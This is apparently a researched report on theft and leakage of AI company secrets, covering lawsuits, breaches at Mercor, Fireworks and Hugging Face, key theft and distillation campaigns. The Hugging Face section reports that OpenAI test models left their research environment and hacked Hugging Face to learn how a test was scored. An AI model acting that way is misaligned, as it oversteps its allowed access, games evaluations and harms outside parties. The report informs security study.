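In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, developer of the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later. xAI says Li copied confidential files in late July and that it discovered this in August from its security logs. Li has denied wrongdoing, The Free Press Journal reports in *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

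The suit against OpenAI alleged a wider pattern involving eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. According to a summary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the amended complaint alleges that Li uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal accounts and later opened those accounts from OpenAI's network. It also alleges that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, used AirDrop to copy code for running xAI's models, and that a finance executive took the plans for new data centres. The summary mentions source code and business plans but no weights.

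OpenAI answered that the complaint did not allege that OpenAI had acquired, used or known about any of xAI's secrets. Its lawyers added that it did not want trade secrets from a company that was "failing in the marketplace". Judge Rita Lin agreed with the legal argument and dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026).

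xAI tried again in March, after failing to get a six-month extension to strengthen its claims, and on 15 June Lin dismissed the new version for good. Asking a new employee about his past work does not amount to encouraging him to steal, she ruled, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

Lin's rulings do not establish whether the employees took anything. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The best evidence of what OpenAI knew or used would be in its own files, but a company usually cannot demand a competitor's files until its complaint passes this test. The rule protects employers from expensive, speculative searches by their competitors, but a company whose secrets are being used by a competitor can lose because it cannot get the evidence.

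### Engineers who worked on self-driving cars

The older American cases involve self-driving cars, which also depend on machine learning. In February 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber. Waymo alleged that its engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, shortly before he left to found a company that Uber then bought. Many of the files concerned lidar, the laser sensor that a car uses to measure its surroundings. Waymo grew more suspicious a year after the downloads, when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board.

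Uber denied using Waymo's secrets. The companies settled in February 2018, and Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file, an internal progress report, and was sentenced to eighteen months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of the sentence.

Apple caught Xiaolang Zhang much faster. Zhang, who worked on the company's secret car project, resigned in April 2018 and said he was going to join a Chinese carmaker. Apple checked his network activity and the security cameras, and the FBI arrested him at San Jose airport that July. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received a 120-day sentence.

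Prosecutors accuse another Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, of taking source code for the whole self-driving system. Agents searched his home in June 2018, and that night he flew to China. The public learned of the case only when the Justice Department announced the charges in May 2023, almost five years after the search. He has not stood trial.

### The Beijing judgment on a copied model

Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, offered an effect that used a neural network to turn people on camera into comic-book characters. Douyin's operator sued Yiruike, the company behind the camera app B612, over a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in Douyin's favour on appeal.

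The court compared the two models and found their structure and parameters so similar that it treated Yiruike's as a copy. It held that Douyin had invested in developing and training its model, and that the model's structure and parameters gave Douyin a competitive advantage worth protecting. The court based its civil ruling on the general clause of China's law against unfair competition, which requires companies to act honestly and respect business ethics. The ruling did not depend on trade-secret law or copyright.

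The parameters are the weights, so this comes very close to a judicial finding that one company copied another's weights. Distillation and a shared drawing style would both be poor explanations for the match, because neither reproduces the weights.

Still, the judgment is weak evidence about the security of frontier models. An image effect needs only a small network, and an app that draws the effect on users' phones has to send them the weights. Someone could then copy the weights without breaking into a server. The judgment is firmer on whose model it was than on how Yiruike obtained it.

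### The cases side by side

The table shows the detection lag from the first known copying, and marks which entries rest on allegations.

| Case | What was taken | By whom | Detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on chips, machines and software | Linwei Ding, employee | About 19 months | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned; both sides appealing |
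| xAI, 2025 | Source code (alleged) | Xuechen Li, employee; he denies wrongdoing | Weeks (alleged) | Separate suit against Li; suit against OpenAI dismissed |
| Waymo, 2015 | Documents and designs, mostly for sensors | Anthony Levandowski, employee | About a year | Civil settlement; guilty plea on one file; pardon |
| Apple, 2018 | Documents and hardware | Xiaolang Zhang, employee | Days or weeks | Guilty plea; 120 days |
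| Apple, 2018 | Source code (alleged) | Weibao Wang, employee | Weeks (alleged) | Charged; left for China |
| Douyin | Model structure and weights | Yiruike, a competitor | Not established | Liable for unfair competition |

Every individual in the table was an employee with legitimate access, and nearly all were leaving for a competitor or a start-up. They took documents and code, which an engineer can read and use in a new job. Large weight files are harder to remove, since Ding's method of copying material through Apple Notes would not work for a terabyte of weights, and fewer people in a well-run company can open them.

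That may be why weights are missing from the American cases, but the table is not enough to confirm it, because weights would also be missing if the people who steal them were better at hiding it or if companies dealt with such thefts privately. The true average detection lag is almost certainly longer than these cases suggest, because the table leaves out thefts that nobody has discovered.

### Who ends up in court

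A prosecutor needs a suspect who can be named and arrested. An employer has the name, address and badge records of an employee who copies files. If the thief is a foreign hacker, investigators may find only a rented server in a third country, and even if they identify him, his government is unlikely to hand him over. Employees can also escape arrest. Wang was suspected early and still got away, and Ding would have been in Beijing a day after the search of his home if he had kept to his booking.

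Lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the buyer is overseas, as Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About* (2026) points out. In July 2026, the Justice Department permanently dropped an economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after fifteen years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The trial had already begun, which makes the decision highly unusual. The case did not involve AI, but prosecutors seldom get closer to putting a foreign state's company before a jury. The United States first used sanctions against trade-secret theft in February 2026, partly because sanctions don't require an arrest.

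Prosecutors also depend on the victim's cooperation. In the Ding case, Google supplied the logs, camera footage and documents, and Ding's lawyers then argued in open court that the company's confidentiality labels made no sense. A company can avoid all of this by not reporting a theft, and it may have commercial reasons to do so. Court records are therefore a good source on employees who stole from a cooperative company and whom the police could arrest, but a very poor source on foreign intelligence services.

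### How a trial can expose the secret

To prove that information is a trade secret, the owner has to explain what it is. The jury in the Ding case read more than a hundred of Google's internal documents, and Ding's lawyers and expert witnesses had to see them too. American trials are normally open to the public, so without special precautions, a trial could reveal more to competitors than the thief did.

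The law on economic espionage requires judges to issue whatever orders are necessary to keep trade secrets confidential, as long as the defendant gets a fair trial. If a judge orders the disclosure of a secret, the government can appeal immediately instead of waiting for the verdict. In civil cases the judge usually issues a *protective order*, which limits who may read the other side's material. The most sensitive files often go only to outside lawyers and approved experts, so the competitor's engineers never see them. Judges can also seal exhibits and clear the courtroom during technical testimony.

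A company that sues has to describe its secret with some precision, or the judge may dismiss the case. A competitor can learn from that description which parts of a large system the owner considers most valuable. This is a particular problem for algorithmic insights, since one sentence in a court filing may give away a training method.

Weights are easier to protect at trial. An expert can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for the developer's copy and the suspect's. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, and the weights don't have to be shown in court. If the suspect has altered his copy, an expert can compare the weights under seal. The rest of the evidence poses a greater risk. A developer would have to show how it protected the weights, and the prosecution would have to explain how the thief got past those protections, which might help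 other thieves.

This secrecy leaves outsiders with little to check. The public version of the Ding indictment describes each category of secrets in a sentence or so, which shows that the files concerned chip design but not how good the designs were. Nobody outside the case can judge whether the documents would have saved a competitor years of work, or how much of their content was already in Google's patents. Settlements can leave even less to check. Waymo and Uber settled on the fifth day of their trial, so no jury decided which of Waymo's designs were trade secrets or whether Uber had used them.

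## Breaches at AI companies and their data suppliers

Outside hackers rarely end up in court, but some of their break-ins become known through company statements, extortionists' posts and press reports. Companies have reason to understate what was taken, to reassure their customers, while extortionists have good reason to exaggerate it, to get paid. Journalists usually can't inspect the stolen files, so they report both versions.

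The main case involving proprietary training data is the March 2026 breach of Mercor, which produces such data for several leading developers. The main case involving weights is a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies. Fireworks confirmed in November 2026 that the break-in had affected some customers' unfinished models.

### How the intruder reached Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce material for training AI models. Its customers include the rival AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

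The attack began when a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Through Trivy, the group obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. Programmers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

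TeamPCP used the credentials to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get Python software. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. In version 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions searched the computer for passwords and for the keys to cloud accounts, databases and AI services, and sent what they found to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's name.

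The Next Web reports that the poisoned versions were online for only about forty minutes. That was long enough, because many companies' systems fetch new versions automatically.

According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to the people affected, the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The Next Web and a lawsuit against Mercor both date the poisoning to 27 March, but that would mean the intruder had access three days before the malware was released. Mercor's dates are probably right, since they come from a forensic investigation.

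Mercor says that it detected and blocked the intruder quickly. Six days is short compared with the nineteen months that Google took to discover Linwei Ding's copying, but the four terabytes that the attackers later claimed to have taken would take about nine hours to copy at one gigabit per second.

### What Lapsus$ claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for tricking employees out of their passwords, claimed on its website to have stolen the data. It is unclear how the gang got it. Researchers at the security company Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently started working with Lapsus$ and similar groups, so one group may have stolen the credentials and another used them.

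The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported a claim that hundreds of gigabytes were stolen, while Nolan reported a claim of up to four terabytes. The Next Web breaks down the larger figure into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These numbers come from the hackers and from court filings, which may just repeat what the hackers wrote.

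Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include workplace messages from Slack, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had at least some real data, but nobody had independently verified the extent or authenticity of the material, according to the security news site teiss.

At first Mercor confirmed only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$. On 25 June, after an investigation with Google's Mandiant and other outside experts, Mercor (2026) announced that the breach had affected sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It did not say how many people that was or how much data the intruder had taken.

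A lawsuit filed on 1 April put the number of people affected at more than 40,000. That is less than one percent of five million, so the lawsuit and Mercor could both be right. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Some of the accusations, which Mercor disputes, concern its own conduct, such as monitoring contractors' computers and using recorded interviews to train AI models.

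### What is known about the clients' material

Mercor's clients had reason to fear that the intruder had copied the datasets, meaning the questions, answers and ratings that the experts had produced, and had also learned how the clients design their training. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, wrote that the breach may have exposed criteria for selecting data, rules for labelling it and training strategies. A competitor could use these algorithmic insights without having any of the original examples.

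Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not stop its projects. Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly examining its exposure.

There is little public evidence that client datasets were among the stolen files. Nolan called the reports of their theft unconfirmed, and the published breakdown of the four terabytes has no category for client data. The source code or Slack messages could still contain some client material, such as a client engineer's explanation of what counts as a good answer.

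Mercor admits that the breach affected its clients, but called the impact on customer information "very limited". It said many customers operate on their own platforms, so their data was not on Mercor's systems. It did not say what the other customers had lost. Mercor privately gave each customer the findings that concerned them. Those findings could show what was lost, but the customers have little reason to publish them.

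Meta later ended its work with Mercor altogether after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which can only be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that in July Mercor was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October.

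That commercial success is some evidence that the loss was not disastrous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google presumably knew what their own investigations had found, and at least one of them would probably have followed Meta if Mercor had lost their most valuable datasets. But they may also have stayed because they needed Mercor's experts and could not easily find them elsewhere.

An intruder downloaded personal data from Mercor, and the breach affected some customer information. It is still unknown whether the breach affected any client's training data.

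### Mistral's source code

In May 2026, hackers offered about 450 of Mistral's source code repositories for sale for $25,000. Mistral disputed the hackers' account. Two years earlier, an employee of one of Mistral's customers had leaked miqu, a Mistral model.

The number of repositories is a poor measure of how serious the theft was, because a repository can contain anything from a single engineer's test script to a whole training system. Companies also usually store large weight files outside repositories, because repository software handles them poorly.

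The price, about $56 per repository, is similarly hard to interpret. It is so far below the cost of developing a model that the sellers probably did not believe they had a complete one. But stolen code would be cheap even if it were valuable, because a buyer can't inspect all of it before paying, has no legal recourse if cheated, and can't tell how many others have bought the same files.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

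Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems the same week it detected it. Its servers automatically process the code or templates that some datasets include to prepare the data for use. The attack began when a malicious dataset used two flaws in this process to run its own commands on one of the servers. The intruder then took control of the machine, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

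The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days.

Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack but didn't know whose it was. Five days after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had identified its own models as the source of the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability.

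According to OpenAI, the models moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated what the models had been trying to do and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

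The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets, but nothing suggests that anyone wanted them for training or for sale. The company found no tampering with public models. This does not rule out copying, since an intruder can copy a private model without changing a public one.

In September a legal non-profit sued OpenAI and asked the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

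### Unfinished models at Fireworks AI

Fireworks, which specialises in running open-weight models and has more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using internal credentials to obtain customers' secrets, such as passwords and access keys. On 24 October an intruder got into its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them.

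After the first break-in, Fireworks announced that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It corrected this statement on 9 November. Its investigation had found that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Early statements that a company has found no evidence of theft deserve little weight, because the company may not have finished looking.

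The International AI Safety Report stated that there were no confirmed thefts of model weights up to December 2025. Fireworks' announcement does not contradict this, but the same statement about late 2026 would need to mention Fireworks.

How usable the stolen weights are depends on what "incomplete" means. If the customers had not finished training the models, the weights would still run, though probably not as well as the final version. If the intruder got only some of the files for each model, the copies might not run at all. A Chinese summary of the announcement, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), uses a phrase that means "unfinished model weights", which fits the first reading. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* mentions model weights without calling them incomplete.

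Reports also differ on when the intruders reached this material. Claims Journal links the affected models and datasets to the first break-in, while Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that the hackers also obtained datasets and other AI-related data in the second.

The models were probably adapted versions of open-weight ones, given Fireworks' main business. Anyone can download the original models for free, so a thief would gain only the customer's adaptation. The adaptation could still be valuable if the customer had trained the model on private data. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a closed frontier model was stolen.

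### What Fireworks' customers lost

Three of Fireworks' customers have described their own losses. The ride-hailing company Uber lost images of drivers' licences, and notices in three American states alone list 7,870 people. A driver has sued Fireworks. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), the intruder opened Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials, and Fireworks did not notify Uber until 9 October. Uber had set up alerts, but none went off because the credentials were valid and Fireworks allowed that kind of data transfer.

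Notion, which makes software for organising work, had given Fireworks chat transcripts to classify. The hackers accessed transcripts from fewer than one percent of Notion customers' workspaces, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). Notion learned of the incident on 2 November, but it was four days before Fireworks told it that the hackers might have accessed customer data.

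Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, lost the material closest to training data. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of recorded coding sessions, most from 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains that the recordings came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use them for training. They show step by step how an AI assistant handles real programming tasks, and a competitor could learn a lot from them.

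The thief, however, was interested in the passwords and access keys that some of the recordings contained. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that he used these credentials to get into other services that Cursor relied on, and copied archived source code and customer-support data. On 29 October he put a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about eleven hours. Up to 5,000 users received it.

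This chain of events comes from Cursor's own account. It shows that training data can be valuable to a thief who does not intend to train a model.

### Files left open by mistake

Some companies have exposed their own files without any break-in. In 2023, Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through a link they posted on GitHub. The link was meant to let others download open-source models, but it opened an entire storage account. The account held backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could also change the files, and so could have hidden malicious code in the models. Microsoft disabled the link and said that no customer data had been exposed.

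The leak of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 was also Anthropic's own mistake. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), a machine-written summary, says the leak was not a hack but warns that the code could help future attackers.

### Using a model without having its weights

In April 2026, press reports described unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic had made the model available only to selected organisations. PYMNTS wrote that the model had reportedly found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

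But someone can use a model without having its weights, which stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. A vendor with permission to use the model normally has a password or an access key rather than a copy of the weights.

Anthropic can therefore end unauthorised use by cancelling the key. Until then, it can log the intruder's questions and block dangerous ones. The intruder can't retrain the model to remove its refusals, but can still do harm, for example by asking the model to find flaws in a bank's software. The intruder also keeps any answers already received.

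Criminals steal companies' keys to AI services and use the models at the victims' expense or sell the access, a practice called *LLMjacking*. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers, including Fireworks, that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group.

Infobae describes two stolen keys that Wiz tracked. In both cases, someone tested the key within half an hour of getting it, then waited several days before using it heavily. One key then accounted for about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours. The other accounted for about 1.7 million in 13 hours, of which more than a million succeeded. Together, the calls cost over $100,000 at list prices. Greig reports that Google investigators have seen fraudulent charges of up to $1 million at individual companies.

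A key is often more useful to these criminals than a file of weights, because it gives them access to the best closed models and the victim pays for the chips. A gang that stole the weights would have to find its own servers to run them on. According to 杨, the Fireworks intruders were also after keys to resell, so they may have come across the unfinished models by accident.

### Where the intruders got in

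In November 2025, OpenAI had a breach through another supplier, Mixpanel, which collected data on how developers used OpenAI's services. Hackers got into Mixpanel by sending fraudulent text messages, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They took names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no weights or training data. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and notified the affected users.

The table compares the entry points in that case and five others.

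| Incident | First way in | Where the weakness was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Fraudulent text messages to Mixpanel | Supplier |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Poisoned LiteLLM library | Supplier |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access through a vendor (reported) | Supplier |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset | Its own data processing |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Misused internal credentials | Fireworks itself |
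| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Break-in at a cloud provider | Supplier |

A supplier was the weak point in four of the six cases. Fireworks was in turn the weak point for Uber, Notion and Cursor, and Mercor may have been one for its clients. Six publicised incidents are too few to estimate how often suppliers are the weak point, but they are probably a common problem. An AI developer can restrict its weights to a few well-guarded machines, but it often has to share training data with the people who produce it and customer data with the companies that process it.

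Stolen credentials were also important in most of the cases. They make an intruder look like a legitimate user, which is why Uber's alerts did not go off. Restricting what a key can do helps only partly. Cursor's key allowed Fireworks to read the recorded sessions but not to change them, and read access was enough to steal them.

### How the incidents became public

The Mercor and Mistral breaches drew attention while criminals were advertising the stolen files. Hugging Face and Fireworks announced that they had been broken into, and OpenAI disclosed the Mixpanel breach and its own models' attack on Hugging Face. The press reported the unauthorised access to Mythos. Company announcements were therefore more common than publicity from criminals, which played a part in two of the seven break-ins and cases of unauthorised access in this section.

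OpenAI, by contrast, did not publicly disclose a 2023 breach of its internal messaging system before a newspaper reported it the following year. Even the voluntary announcements were made under some pressure. Fireworks could hardly have kept its break-ins secret for long, because Uber and Notion had to explain to their own users what had happened.

An extortion gang copies a company's files and threatens to publish or sell them unless the company pays. To add pressure and make the threat credible, it names the company on its website and posts samples. A company that pays early enough may never be named there. The Next Web reported that Lapsus$ had begun to auction the Mercor data, which suggests that Mercor had not paid by then.

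Extortionists therefore mostly reveal breaches at companies that refused to pay or took too long to decide. The gangs also prefer material that frightens many people or sells easily, such as identity documents and passwords. An obscure training dataset might be worth more to a competitor but would be less useful for extortion.

Gangs publish samples, which company statements almost never include, but a sample of real Slack messages does not prove that the gang has four terabytes of data or a client's training plans. Company statements are most reliable when they contain something embarrassing. Mercor had no reason to invent an intruder downloading its data, so that admission is more credible than its description of the effect on its customers as "very limited", which it had an obvious reason to give.

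## Accusations of copying a model through its answers

Most public talk of "stolen" AI models is about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without taking its weights. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused eight Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. They named the companies and gave figures in the millions, but outsiders can check very little of the evidence.

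### How a copier uses the answers

In the simplest form of distillation, the copier fine-tunes a model to predict another model's saved replies token by token. A developer distilling its own large model into a smaller one can also use the probability that the large model assigned to every possible next token, which carries more information than the output token alone. Customers of a closed model usually see little more than the output text.

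The most useful text for copying a model is its reasoning, because a worked solution teaches more than a bare answer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a similar method by Alibaba, which included a fixed instruction in each request to make Claude show its reasoning first, then used the results to fine-tune its Qwen models.

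A copier can also use a stronger model's answers without training its own model to imitate them. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The copier can also prompt the stronger model to write thousands of new exercises for this kind of training.

A developer that trains on another model's answers saves time, money and chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the answers are generated on American hardware, which leaves a Chinese developer's own scarce chips free for other work. Others can then distil from that developer's model.

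### What a distilled model lacks

A stolen copy has all of the original's abilities immediately, while a distilled model mostly learns what the copier thought to ask about, and may learn it only superficially. As ziyunli notes, Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that imitators picked up a model's style without its underlying ability. Training on reasoning and grades probably passes on more than the plain imitation they studied. Microsoft AI (2026) still considers distilled ability less robust and harder to steer, which limits how far later training can improve it. Microsoft had an interest in that conclusion, because it was explaining why its own new model should learn its abilities rather than inherit them from another model.

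Distillation also demands more of the copier, who needs a good model of their own and the means to train it, whereas someone with stolen weights only has to run them. If an exchange (one request and its reply) averages 2,000 tokens, the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, with 151 million exchanges, would have yielded about 300 billion tokens. That is less than one percent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3, so distilled answers can't replace pre-training. They could still matter a great deal in post-training, which uses far less text.

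Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. Stolen weights would be little safer, because a thief could train the model to stop refusing such requests.

The bigger difference is that a developer can respond to copying through answers by closing the copier's accounts and hiding more of the model's reasoning, but neither step helps once a model file has been stolen. In October 2026, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). But a copier can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to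 stop than direct attacks.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. In a letter to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. It also wrote that Chinese companies accessed its models through third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

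Anthropic published its first figures eleven days later. It said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and just over 150,000, or about one percent, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The State Department then asked American diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

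In June, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to conduct about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

The most official accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Caixin Global (2026) quotes them as calling distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence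 advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also listed which models each company had targeted.

Anthropic raised its count to seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table uses figures from EconoTimes for five of them. The daily averages are calculated from those figures to make the different periods easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges (more than) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
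|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The Alibaba figure is more than five times the one in Anthropic's letter, although the two periods overlap. Infobae reports a peak of almost three million exchanges a day. Even at that rate, the additional exchanges would have taken about forty days. Either the traffic stayed near its peak for most of the time after the letter, or Anthropic later traced older traffic to Alibaba.

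On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### Replies from China and the dispute over the law

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Anthropic's February accusations, TechInformed reported. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported the statement in the state-run Global Times.

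Anthropic agrees that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to fake accounts, concealment and use without permission. The company does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and like most leading developers it forbids customers to distil its models.

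Breaking those rules is not necessarily a crime. In its February post, Anthropic accused the three companies of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions, using the word "illicit" but never "illegal". News reports were less careful. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) said Anthropic had accused the companies of "illegally extracting capabilities", and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also used "illegally". As of June, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

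Trade-secret law doesn't suit these cases well, because a developer can hardly call an answer secret after sending it to a customer. The claim would be stronger if the copier tricked the model into revealing reasoning that the developer had deliberately hidden. Opening accounts under false names might also count as fraud. A claim for breach of contract looks simpler, but a reseller, not the copier, may have accepted the terms, and an American judgment would be hard to enforce in China. None of the documents described here is a court filing, so no judge has had to decide these questions.

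Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) linked this criticism to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The criticism weakens the developers' moral case but does not affect whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic and OpenAI allege.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims are specific, and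 the other companies could have contradicted them.

But the February post contains no logs, and its one sample prompt is an approximation. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the rest, since logs could expose innocent customers and teach copiers how to avoid detection. Even so, the accuser holds nearly all the evidence and decides how much to release.

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of copying on its own. The February figures work out at under 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with an AI coding tool could use up within days or weeks. Anthropic instead relied on patterns, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers make a copier's requests harder to count by mixing them with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

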